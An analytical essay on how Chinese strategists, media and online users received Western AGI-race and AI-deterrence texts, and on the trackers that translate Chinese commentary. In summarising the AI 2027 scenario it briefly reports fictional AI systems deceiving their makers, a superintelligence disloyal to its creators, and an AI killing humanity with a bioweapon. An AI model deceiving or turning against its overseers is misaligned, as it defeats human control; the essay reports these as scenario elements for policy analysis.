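# How Chinese Strategists Read Western Writing on the AGI Race and AI Deterrence

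## The texts, their Chinese readers and three ways of reading them

Since 2024, American researchers and company heads have published several long texts on what states should do as artificial intelligence approaches and then surpasses human ability. Nearly all of them discuss China at length, usually as a rival the United States must stay ahead of and sometimes as a partner it needs. Some of the plans can work only if people in Beijing read them in a particular way. A threat deters only people who have heard it and believe it, and a proposal that both countries hold back works only if each expects the other to do so. Yet the authors wrote in English, mostly for Washington, and some of them describe the Chinese government as a totalitarian danger to the world. A Chinese reader may take such a text as an offer or a threat, or may decide it doesn't deserve attention.

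Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that this phrase is less loaded than the English one. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of those tasks. The strategic argument is about the step from AGI to superintelligence. Once AI systems can do AI research, they may help build their successors faster, and a lead of a few months at that point could grow into one that no rival can close.

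Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would harm the actor more than the act could benefit it. The best-known form is nuclear deterrence, in which two states both have reason not to attack because each could still destroy the other after being attacked.

### The texts

- June 2024: *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI.
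- March 2025: *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime where states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects that would achieve it.
- April 2025: *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025).
- January 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.
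- July 2026: *AI 2040: Plan A*, the sequel to *AI 2027*. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China strike a verified deal that puts superintelligence off until 2040; Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted the recommendation as a "verified slowdown".

Three more texts belong with these. *2028: Two scenarios* argues for keeping China behind, and *When AI Builds Itself* and *We Must Pace the Frontier* are relevant to slowing AI development.

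Aschenbrenner expects AGI as soon as 2027 and superintelligence soon after, and thinks that whoever has superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares this advantage to the Gulf War, where a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let an American-led coalition destroy the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. He argues that superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two might be just as decisive. He thinks China is behind but could catch up by building more power capacity and data centres than the United States and by stealing algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories.

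Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that when the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated stood to gain little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could win the race with one secret crash programme. He therefore wants the democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years, spend part of it on safety, and offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules in return for non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits. The chapter's "we" means the United States and its allies, and its practical demands, such as locking down the laboratories, are addressed to Washington and American companies. Lawfare noted at the time that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based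 on the same thesis.

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its systems take over AI research. They measure the effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier rises from 4 with a superhuman coder to 2,000 with superintelligence. China is behind and short of chips. In mid-2026 its leader begins to nationalise AI research around a company called DeepCent, and in early 2027 its spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of OpenBrain's best model. The Americans then find evidence that their AI has been deceiving them, and must decide whether to carry on with China only months behind.

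In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, a small American committee ends up with a loyal superintelligence and gives China's superintelligence, which is disloyal to China, resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. Even this happier ending contains no agreement that a Chinese official could want to sign. AI 2027 says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it aims at accuracy. A November 2025 addition explains that 2027 had been its writers' single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. AI 2027 invited debate from anyone and offered prizes for rival scenarios. Rodriguez and Cox count the American vice-president, JD Vance, among its readers.

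Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* came out on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies, which involve China, than for its warnings. Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He sees five dangers: AI that pursues its own goals, terrorism, the seizure of power, economic upheaval, and the side effects of very fast change. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first among those who might seize power, ahead of competitive democracies, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He says that he has no animus towards China and that the Chinese people would suffer most.

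Amodei's main remedy is to sell China no advanced chips or chipmaking machines, and for the democracies to use the years gained to build more carefully. He calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it much, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. He doubts most kinds of international cooperation on AI, with a narrow exception for biological weapons, because dictatorships do not want mass bioterrorism either. Amodei hopes to convince the world's "thinkers, policymakers, companies, and citizens", but his complaints are about American policymakers who dismiss the risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought Amodei's intended reader was someone who knows the basics but has not thought hard about them. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about American export controls but thinks the "aggressively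 adversarial framing" is a mistake.

These plans depend on Chinese readers in very different ways. Amodei's chip policy could work even if no one in China had read his essay, provided that the controls hold and China does not respond by racing harder. Aschenbrenner's deal requires Chinese leaders to eventually conclude that they have lost, and then to trust a winner that had justified winning by calling their regime a danger to the world. MAIM and *Plan A* depend on Chinese readers from the start.

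### Who the Chinese readers are

Military academics teach and do research at People's Liberation Army universities and academies. They write about AI as a weapon and as a point of weakness, and their job is to assume the worst of an adversary. Researchers at state think tanks and university centres advise officials, and some also meet foreigners in unofficial talks, so they have a professional interest in what an American might agree to. These two groups are the strategists proper. State media print what the authorities want or at least permit. Technology media are mostly commercial. They include news sites, financial portals, and accounts on the messaging service WeChat such as AI Era and Synced, which each have millions of followers and earn their money from fast, dramatic stories. The last group is the public, which is most visible on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the video site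 Bilibili.

Chinese responses in the first days after *AI 2027* appeared show how much two of these groups can differ. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, covers nine items, nearly all from 4 to 7 April of that year. AI Era published an article within a day, but its timeline left out every event involving China. On Zhihu, in a thread with some 155,000 views, many users objected to China being cast as the villain, and some suspected that the authors had made their predictions to sway American policy. The article alone would suggest that Chinese readers had overlooked the US-China rivalry, and the thread alone that they noticed it more than anything else.

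The groups' readings differ partly because they had different texts. The Zhihu users seem to have read the English original, while AI Era's readers got an edited summary. Political risk also limits what some writers can publish, since an editor with millions of followers has more to lose from a politically awkward paragraph than an anonymous commenter has. The groups also differ in how close they are to decisions. A colonel who teaches strategy may have few readers, but some of them write doctrine, while a popular account may have a million readers without reaching anyone who does.

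These labels can mislead. AI Era's article on *AI 2027* went from WeChat to the portal Sina Finance and then to The Paper, a state-owned news site. Its appearance in state media is poor evidence of what the state thinks, because The Paper was republishing a technology outlet's work. The largest survey so far, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), by a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on 61 Chinese sources about four of the texts. The only state-affiliated attention it found was two items picked up by The Paper and one discussion of *Superintelligence Strategy* at a state-backed think tank. The survey found serious and often sympathetic engagement, which is good evidence about technology media and their audience. It also suggests that such commentators may have significant influence over policymakers, which is possible but needs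 evidence from policymakers themselves.

### Offer, threat or noise

A text is a *coordination signal* if it leads its reader to expect restraint from the other side and to consider matching it. It is a *threat* if the reader takes it as evidence that the author, or the author's country, means to harm China or hold it back. It is *noise* if the people who matter never read it, or read it without changing what they expect or do. Nobody can observe a reader's expectations directly, but each reading should show in what the reader writes afterwards.

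| Reading | Cites | Proposes | Fears | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination signal | Passages on loss of control, accidents, verification | A matching step, usually with conditions | A race that neither side controls | Hostile remarks, or answers them and moves on |
| Threat | Chip denial, sabotage, decisive advantage | Self-reliance, better-protected data centres, faster development | Containment or attack | Conditional offers and shared dangers |
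| Noise | Nothing, or the author's fame and predictions | Nothing for the state to do | Lost jobs, or nothing | The rivalry itself |

Omission is the weakest of these marks, because an editor may drop a paragraph about the CCP out of concern for the censor rather than for peace. A proposal is stronger evidence, especially if it would require China to give something up, since a writer in a state institution takes a small risk by making it. Attention alone proves little. AI Frontiers attributes a second wave of Chinese articles on *Situational Awareness*, a year after it appeared, to the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund.

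The threat reading can do damage even if no official adopts it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, and it concerns a government plan, which carries more weight than an essay. Still, it is plausible that American talk of a race for dominance weakens the case for guardrails in China, and an essay would have the same effect if Chinese officials believed it was close to policy.

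Deterrence complicates the scheme, because a deterrent text is supposed to frighten. But it threatens sabotage only if a state makes a bid for dominance. A Chinese strategist who takes in both the threat and the condition has a reason for restraint, while one who takes in only the threat learns that Americans are discussing attacks on data centres and has a reason to protect China's data centres and hurry.

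### What a public text needs in order to coordinate two rivals

Two ideas from game theory help explain when published words can change what a rival does. One is the focal point, from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers work only because each person expects the other to think of them too. Schelling applied the idea to war, where enemies who cannot negotiate may still settle on a limit that stands out, such as using no poison gas. A limit that allowed "some gas" would leave open how much and where.

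A widely read text might supply a focal point of this kind for AI. "No superintelligence" has some of the simplicity of "no gas", though people would disagree about the definition. A verified slowdown lasting a decade looks more like "some gas", because somebody has to settle how slow development should be, how to measure it, and who inspects. It may still be a good idea, but readers cannot converge on it merely by having read about it.

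The other idea is cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice from the sender and bind nobody. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), worked out how much such messages can convey. Suppose a sender knows how dangerous a technology is, a number *θ* equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A receiver chooses a level of caution and wants it to equal *θ*. The sender wants it to equal *θ* + *b*, where *b* measures how far their interests diverge. If the receiver took precise reports at face value, the sender would always exaggerate, so the receiver has no reason to believe them. The sender can at most convey a rough range. With two ranges, "low" and "high", the sender has no incentive to misreport only if the line between them is at ½ − 2*b*. When *b* reaches ¼, that line reaches zero, so no message is credible and the receiver does best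 to ignore everything the sender says. An American who wants China to be cautious regardless of the danger is in the position of a sender with a large *b*, even if the warning is sincere.

Promises of restraint have a related problem. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann considered games in which both players do best if both cooperate, but each wants the other to cooperate even when planning not to. A player will therefore propose cooperation whether or not they intend to cooperate, so the listener learns nothing about their intentions from the proposal. Likewise, the United States would ask China to slow down whether it planned to slow down itself or to race.

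From this follow four conditions for a public text to coordinate two rivals.

A text has to reach people with some influence over decisions, with the relevant passages still in it. Access is not the obstacle, since all four of the texts AI Frontiers surveyed appear, according to its report, to be freely accessible in mainland China.

Anyone can make a claim, so readers need some other reason to believe it: a sacrifice the author has already made, a way to check the claim, or the author's record of meaning what they say. That record can also count against an author. Alexandr Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM, had taken out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* weeks earlier to tell Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". A Chinese analyst who knows both documents may reasonably wonder which to believe.

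Its author has to speak for someone who can act, such as a company or a government. Amodei can make commitments for Anthropic but not for the United States. Eric Schmidt, another of the three, once chaired a national commission on AI, which gives his views some standing but doesn't make them policy. Kokotajlo and his co-authors speak only for themselves. Chinese readers may still suppose that a prominent American is floating an idea on the government's behalf. They would then give the text's hostile passages, as much as its friendly ones, an authority that its author never had.

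Finally, each side has to know that the other has read the text, because a focal point depends on what each expects the other to expect. Vance's familiarity with *AI 2027* would help only if someone comparably influential in Beijing had read it too, and each knew that the other had.

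## How outsiders know what Chinese readers say: CSET, Concordia AI and ChinAI

Most people outside China who want to know how Chinese writers have reacted to *AI 2027* or MAIM cannot read the originals, and those who can have time for only a small fraction of them. They depend on trackers, which are organisations and newsletters that collect, translate or summarise Chinese writing on AI for readers abroad. The best known are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, Concordia AI in Beijing, and ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. None of them set out to collect Chinese reactions to Western strategy texts, and their publications contain very few.

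### CSET and ETO Scout

CSET serves policymakers, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes briefing congressional staff, advising the Pentagon and testifying before committees. An in-house team translates Chinese documents in full, and anyone can propose a text through a request form. The team's manager, Ben Murphy, spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, according to his CSET staff profile, *Ben Murphy*.

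CSET mostly translates documents that an American official might need to look up. In the summer of 2026 its *Reports* page listed seven translations, all of official documents: three government plans (for the electronics industry, AI in education and industrial data), a draft policy on training datasets, a list of 67 technologies to commercialise, a safety standard for generative AI, and a draft regulation on ethics reviews.

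Careful translation is also slow. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) lists when five documents on AI standards and safety appeared in Chinese and in English. The quickest translation took five weeks and the slowest, of a standard, took 19 months. By then the government had issued the standard's final version, though CSET could find no public copy. Such a delay does little harm when the subject is a law that stays in force for years, but it matters more for reactions to an essay that writers may stop discussing after a few weeks.

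CSET sometimes translates or studies Chinese commentary. It has published a 2018 article in which a Chinese state think tank praised the American integration of military and civilian industry as a model. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines Chinese scholars' views on whether such models can lead to general AI, a technical question rather than a strategic one.

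For quick coverage of Chinese writing, CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs Scout, a feed of short English summaries. ETO's *Introducing Scout* says ETO built it because there is too much Chinese writing even for professionals to follow, and most foreigners don't know where to look. According to ETO's *Documentation*, editors look through new articles from 13 sources, including technology sites, a business magazine, electronics trade portals, the science ministry's newspaper and CSET analysts' own reading. Software translates the title, author and date, and a language model drafts the summary. One editor checks the draft against the original, and a second reviews it. Subscribers get a link to the full article but not its text. About every two months, the editors also send out a list of favourites based on what they call their "informal, subjective judgment".

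Scout's sources do not include AI Era, Synced, The Paper or Zhihu, where AI Frontiers found much of the Chinese discussion of strategy texts. They also omit the military's newspaper and the journals of foreign-policy think tanks. Scout's editors reject any article that merely summarises a foreign development "without meaningful elaboration or commentary relevant to China". This rule suits readers who want news of Chinese technology, but it would probably have excluded AI Era's summary of *AI 2027*.

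### Concordia AI

Concordia AI takes part in the AI safety field it reports on. It tests models for dangerous behaviour, holds a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and receives foreign delegations. Staff members Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write most of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. A typical item gives the background to a document or event, then its content, then its "implications", which are Concordia's own interpretation.

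Many issues of AI Safety in China have had a section on expert views. In issue #23, from late 2025, that section covered three pieces. Chinese legal scholars and company staff wrote in the journal *Science* about regulation. Li Yan, who directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a national security think tank, gave an interview on technological competition with the United States. Han Honggui, a computer science dean, wrote about AI and cybersecurity in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. None of the summaries mentions a Western strategy text. The editors seem to choose pieces that bear on AI safety, so a scholar who regards American talk of superintelligence as a trick to hold China back, and who has no interest in safety, is unlikely to appear.

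Concordia also publishes a longer report, *State of AI Safety in China*. The first edition came out in 2023 and the latest on 14 July 2026, with a companion website. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recommends the report to newcomers for Chinese regulation, technical standards and diplomacy; the 2025 edition has 14 pages on international governance. The report is a good source on what Chinese institutions have done about AI safety, but it is unlikely to show what anyone thought of a particular American essay.

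### ChinAI

In ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, Jeffrey Ding, who teaches at George Washington University, advises anyone who wants to understand China to "read the stuff that smart Chinese people are reading and writing". Most weeks he chooses and translates a piece himself, and he told the McKinsey Global Institute that it was usually one he had "really enjoyed reading that week".

Every two or three months, Ding lets ChinAI's readers choose the next week's translation. According to *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, he previews ten articles, nearly always from the past week or so, and readers vote by email or in the comments. Votes from paying subscribers carry extra weight. Readers can choose only among the articles Ding has picked, and they are people who follow Chinese AI in English.

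In that round, in the summer of 2026, the options included articles on companion robots that owners abandon within a month and on the new price of a popular chatbot. One article, by Ruixiang Li of Xiamen University, came close to the subject of strategy texts. Li argued that American AI companies had become almost sovereign powers and that China should not let its own go the same way. But Li's subject, at least in Ding's preview, was the companies' power, not anything they had published about China. In October the vote went to an essay on American dominance of the world's data centres. Ding noted in *ChinAI Newsletter* that the essay dated from 2024.

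### How rare the commentary is

| Tracker | Output counted | Items | Chinese commentary on a Western strategy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Translations listed in summer 2026 | 7 | 0 |
| ETO Scout | Editors' picks, March to July 2026 | 58 | 0 |
| Concordia AI | Newsletter posts, May to October 2026 | 12 | 1 at most |
| ChinAI | Issues, March to June 2026 | 12 | 0 |

These counts are based on titles and summaries, so they would miss a passing mention. The Scout figure combines two ETO lists of 29 items each, *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026) and *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Ten of the 58 items are CSET's translations of official documents, and most of the rest concern companies, chips, robots and minerals. One electronics portal supplied 14 of the 29 items on the later list. The possible exception at Concordia is a September brief whose subtitle includes "Pacing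 the Frontier", which refers to the proposal to slow the most advanced AI. One of the 12 ChinAI issues concerns a strategy text, but Ding wrote the text himself.

Ding is willing to translate such material when he finds it. In 2018, six years before *Situational Awareness*, he devoted a whole issue of ChinAI, *The Bostrom of China*, to an essay on superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

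Commentary of this kind is rare in the trackers, but Chinese writers do discuss the texts. One researcher who searched for such commentary directly found the 61 sources in AI Frontiers' survey. Most of those came from technology media, however, and where the trackers list nothing by strategists, we can't tell whether the strategists have written nothing or their writing hasn't been translated.

Outsiders can miss even prominent Chinese writing on AGI. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, gave a full page to an essay on AGI and warfare by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. According to *PLA Daily Translation* (2026), a post on LessWrong, one newsletter noted the essay briefly that March, and a specialist blog published a partial translation with errors a year after the original. The post then provided another translation, made with help from AI. If a full-page essay in the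 military's newspaper took a year to be even partly translated, a paragraph about MAIM in a think-tank journal could easily go unnoticed.

### Why ChinAI #360 is not a Chinese reading

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (issue #360) came out on 26 May 2026, twelve days after Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. It is Ding's own critique of Anthropic's paper. Ding is a scholar at an American university and has written a book on how technologies spread. The issue contains no translation and no Chinese reaction to the paper, although the usual note at the bottom describes the newsletter as translations of "Chinese-language musings on AI".

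Anthropic argued that whichever government controls a powerful new model could put it to military use within weeks, and that the United States should tighten its chip controls while it can still secure a lead. Ding disputes seven assumptions behind this argument. His main objection is that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also does not accept that China would put equally good AI to use faster than the United States would, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, the drawbacks of chip controls matter more, because China has time to build its own chip industry.

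Ding accepts that AI may be different if it speeds up its own development. But he points to an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product and the engineers, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up its code. One reader commented that Ding had not taken rapid improvement seriously. The reader has a point, because the experiment shows how well the tools worked at one time, while the dispute is about how fast they are improving.

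None of this is evidence of what Beijing thinks, whoever is right. A Chinese strategist could reject Ding's history, accept Anthropic's timeline and conclude that China has two years to secure its supply of chips. But a hurried analyst who searched ChinAI, a newsletter known for its translations from Chinese, for reactions to Anthropic's paper would find issue #360 and might mistake it for a Chinese objection. An issue from September 2026, *Critiquing Anthropic's Variant of Pacing the Frontier*, could be misread in the same way.

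### Three other newsletters

ChinaTalk, run by Jordan Schneider, explains Chinese AI rules and interviews Western policy figures. In its interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra explains why Anthropic favours export controls. Geopolitechs closely follows Chinese law and regulation, including the debate over a general AI law. Of the three, Sinification comes closest to covering the strategists. According to Personal Learnings' *Reading Room*, one subscriber's log, Sinification's January 2026 survey summarised the arguments of more than 25 establishment scholars, including the foreign-policy specialists Jin Canrong and Yan Xuetong. The survey covered diplomacy, economics and governance as well as technology.

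### What selection does to the picture

Accurate translations can still mislead if the choice of texts is one-sided. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* examined 335 Chinese texts and their English translations in Interpret: China, an archive at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It found that the ideological slant came more from the selection of texts than from the wording.

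Concordia looks for people who care about safety. Its headline on the CICIR interview says that a leading think tank "warns of loss of control and strategic misjudgments", and the key takeaways at the top of the issue mention only that warning. Further down, Concordia calls the piece "sharply critical of the United States" and reports Li's view that Washington is treating China as it once treated the Soviet Union and Japan. Someone who stops at the takeaways will see a sign of interest in coordination but miss the reading of US policy as a threat.

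Some CSET teams look for danger from China. According to the annual report, one has been "raising the banner about China’s aggressive pursuit of artificial general intelligence". Another went through nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contract awards related to AI. The contracts are good evidence of who supplies the army with AI, but they don't show what its officers think of an American essay. A team that searches for Chinese pursuit of AGI will find scientists who promise to build it, and some of those promises may be aimed at funders.

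The trackers are less independent of each other than they look. Wagner writes Concordia's newsletter and also helped compile the *China x AI Reference list*. The list's compilers thank Ding and Oliver Guest for comments, and Guest supervised the AI Frontiers survey. When these sources agree, they may be drawing on the same few conversations.

Pieces in English are the easiest to find and often the least informative about debate inside China. In June 2026 a Fudan University site published *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, which drew attention to the company's planned share sale. The piece was probably meant for foreign readers, though its author may well believe every word. Official translations need care too. In China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?*, the political scientist Sabine Mokry reports critical differences between passages from 91 Chinese speeches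 and policy documents and their official English versions.

Some Chinese pages also disappear or become harder to reach. Scout links to an archived copy of each article, but archiving can fail, as it did for one Chinese page on Wagner and colleagues' list. CSET's *Peer Watch* page mentions a *Wall Street Journal* story on China's tighter limits on foreign access to its databases. Politically awkward writing is the most likely to disappear, which would make the surviving record blander than the original debate.

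No tracker can see classified or internal writing. Chinese think tanks and news agencies write confidential reports, known as 内参 (internal reference), for officials. A researcher who publicly dismisses MAIM could be privately advising a ministry on how to protect data centres. This gap is largest for deterrence and sabotage, which states plan for in secret.

### How to weigh a Chinese source

CSIS chooses texts for its archive partly by the affiliations of the author and publisher, how widely the text is cited, and whether it gives the official line or is meant as a signal. Similar criteria can help readers assess a single article.

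- What is the author's post? Li Yan runs an institute at a security think tank, so her views on rivalry with America carry more weight than those of a computer science dean. She still speaks for herself unless the text says otherwise.
- Where did the piece first appear? *Study Times* gives Han's essay more weight than his post does, because its editors choose articles for party officials. A state outlet that reprints a technology site's article has made a much smaller decision.
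- In what language did the author write? A Chinese original is better evidence of domestic debate than an English article. Machine translation will give the gist of it but, as Wagner and colleagues warn, not the significance that a particular word has in party language.
- When did the author write it? The date of the translation can be more than a year out. An article from before March 2025 cannot be a response to MAIM, however similar its ideas.
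- Whom did the author want to persuade? If a Chinese scholar tells Chinese officials, in Chinese, that they should match American restraint, that is strong evidence of a coordination signal. The same words in English to a visiting delegation may be no more than good manners.

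## What was translated, who read it and what was left out

Two studies compare Western strategy texts with Chinese media coverage of them. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines the response to one text in the first days after its release. The larger survey, published in AI Frontiers in May 2026, covers four texts. Its author, Calvin Duff, is a British diplomat on sabbatical who trained in Chinese for two years before a posting to Hong Kong. Both studies found that Chinese outlets passed on the warnings about AI but often left out the material about China. They reach different conclusions about how many people were paying attention.

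### How *AI 2027* lost its China chapters

*AI 2027* went online on 3 April 2025. Less than a day later, AI Era published an article about it, which Sina Finance and The Paper later republished. The headline announced a doomsday timeline in which superintelligence takes over the world in 2027 and humans become NPCs, the background characters of a video game. The article reproduced graphs from *AI 2027* and photographs of two of its authors, and ended with the views of critics who thought the forecast was unscientific.

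The article begins with a timeline, shown here beside the chapters of *AI 2027* up to September 2027, shortly before the story splits into its two endings.

| Date | Chapter in *AI 2027* | Entry in AI Era's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Mid 2025 | Stumbling Agents | none |
| Late 2025 | The World's Most Expensive AI | World's most expensive AI, with its computing power |
| Early 2026 | Coding Automation | Programming becomes automated |
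| Mid 2026 | China Wakes Up | none |
| Late 2026 | AI Takes Some Jobs | AI replaces some jobs |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning | none |
| February 2027 | China Steals Agent-2 | none |
| March 2027 | Algorithmic Breakthroughs | Algorithmic breakthrough, birth of Agent-2 |
| April 2027 | Alignment for Agent-3 | none |
| May 2027 | National Security | none |
| June 2027 | Self-improving AI | AI learns to improve itself |
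| July 2027 | The Cheap Remote Worker | AGI |
| August 2027 | The Geopolitics of Superintelligence | none |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, the Superhuman AI Researcher | Agent-4 surpasses human AI researchers |

AI Era's last entry, for December 2027, gives humans only a few months more in control of their future.

Seven of the fourteen chapters have no entry in the table. Three of the seven are mainly about China, and one of the other four is about alignment, the effort to give an AI the goals its makers intend. An editor who dropped seven chapters at random would lose all three China chapters about one time in ten, so the table alone doesn't prove a deliberate cut. A comparison with the short summary on the *AI 2027* site is better evidence. The site's entry for 2026 is about China's attempt to catch up with the United States, while AI Era's is about automated programming and lost jobs.

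The shortened version also has a mistake, which looks more like the result of haste than an attempt to conceal something. In the original, OpenBrain is already finishing Agent-2 in January, China steals it in February, and the new system in March is Agent-3. AI Era has Agent-2 appear in March, which would leave nothing to steal in February.

The chapters missing from AI Era's timeline cover an American plan to attack China and a possible treaty, as well as Chinese wrongdoing. In February the American president responds to the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. In August the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. In the same chapter, American diplomats consider whether the two countries could halt research together if there were evidence of an AI going rogue, and how they would monitor such an agreement. China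 is afraid of losing the race and interested in arms control, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

### The first days

The nine items in the earlier study are AI Era's article, the Zhihu thread, two videos on Bilibili, a post on the microblogging site Weibo and four blog posts. Judging by the study's descriptions, five of the nine mention the rivalry between China and the United States. With one exception, the items that covered the rivalry most fully had hardly any readers.

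The most faithful retelling appeared on Juejin, a site for programmers. It covered the theft, Taiwan and both endings, and had 24 views after about two weeks. Its author labelled it "a science fiction article", which may have offered some protection. On a personal blog, Liu Wei described the theft and the Chinese AI's betrayal of its makers, but referred to China as 东大, literally "East Big". The study raises the possibility that Liu lives outside the mainland, where a blog like this one would be easier to run.

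In a Bilibili video, a user called 7okis kept most of the early episodes involving China, including the spying, but left out the race ending and the slowdown ending's protests against the Chinese government. 7okis apparently thought the protests were riskier to describe than the spying. The video had 105 views, the same number the study reports for the only full Chinese translation it found, which it attributes to Google's AI model Gemini 2.5. The two may be the same item, in which case the translation was incomplete.

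The other video was a 46-minute excerpt, with Chinese subtitles, from a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander. It leaves out the parts on the race with China, nationalisation and misalignment, and the study suggests that censorship may be the reason. That may be right, but the excerpt consists of the first four parts of the interview in order, and the first missing part is about whether superintelligence can transform science, which is hardly a sensitive topic. The uploader may instead have stopped because subtitling three hours of conversation is a lot of work.

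The exception is the Zhihu thread, which had 155,480 views and at least 36 answers at the time of the study. One user, Hu Yiming, linked *AI 2027* to an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" in circles around OpenAI, a reference to the American project that built the atomic bomb. Hu questioned its assumptions about the difficulty of alignment, warned against developing AGI behind closed doors, and criticised its treatment of China, especially on chips. Another user thought that political instability could upset the timeline. Others dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction". One user was inclined to take it seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had come true.

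Many of the answers were angrier. One user said 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants and asked why its former staff hated China. Some wanted the Chinese government to take Taiwan or to be tougher on the United States. This is close to a threat reading, although the users were anonymous and had no say in policy. Others in the thread cited Amodei, Aschenbrenner and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, so at least some of them knew the Western debate well.

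### Sixty-one sources on four texts

Duff looked for mainland Chinese sources on four texts and found the following.

| Text | Chinese sources | Estimated total readership | Sources mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | No separate figure |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | No separate figure |
| *AI 2027* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
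| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| All four | 61 | No overall figure | 43% |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The liveliest discussion was again on Zhihu, where threads about *AI 2027* reached nearly 200,000 views and threads about Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* drew the least attention, perhaps because deterrence is a more sensitive subject and less interesting to people who follow technology.

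Forty-three per cent of the 61 sources is about 26 articles. If no source is counted under two texts, *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay have 42 sources between them, and their rates of 60% and 18% amount to about twelve and four articles respectively. That leaves about ten of the nineteen articles on *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy*. Both texts are about American strategy towards a rival, yet roughly half of their coverage did not mention the rivalry. The sources among the 61 that did mention it nearly always did so in passing.

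The gap between 60% and 18% probably has two causes. First, China is part of the plot of *AI 2027*, so a summary that omits it is hard to follow, whereas a writer can report all five dangers Amodei discusses without saying which government worries him most. Second, Amodei's essay is blunter about the Communist Party, so a Chinese editor had more reason to be careful with it. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, because no one has counted how many summaries outside China leave out the same things.

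### From a changed word to a missing paragraph

Amodei's essay singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, and Chinese-language versions removed this idea in different ways. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a short digest for American readers, kept his view that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and that its government runs "a high-tech surveillance state". The Chinese account 硅星GenAI wrote about "misuse for seizing power" in general terms. A headhunting firm's translation used "large state entities" where Amodei had written of the Party. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a large financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation that left out the paragraph singling out the Party.

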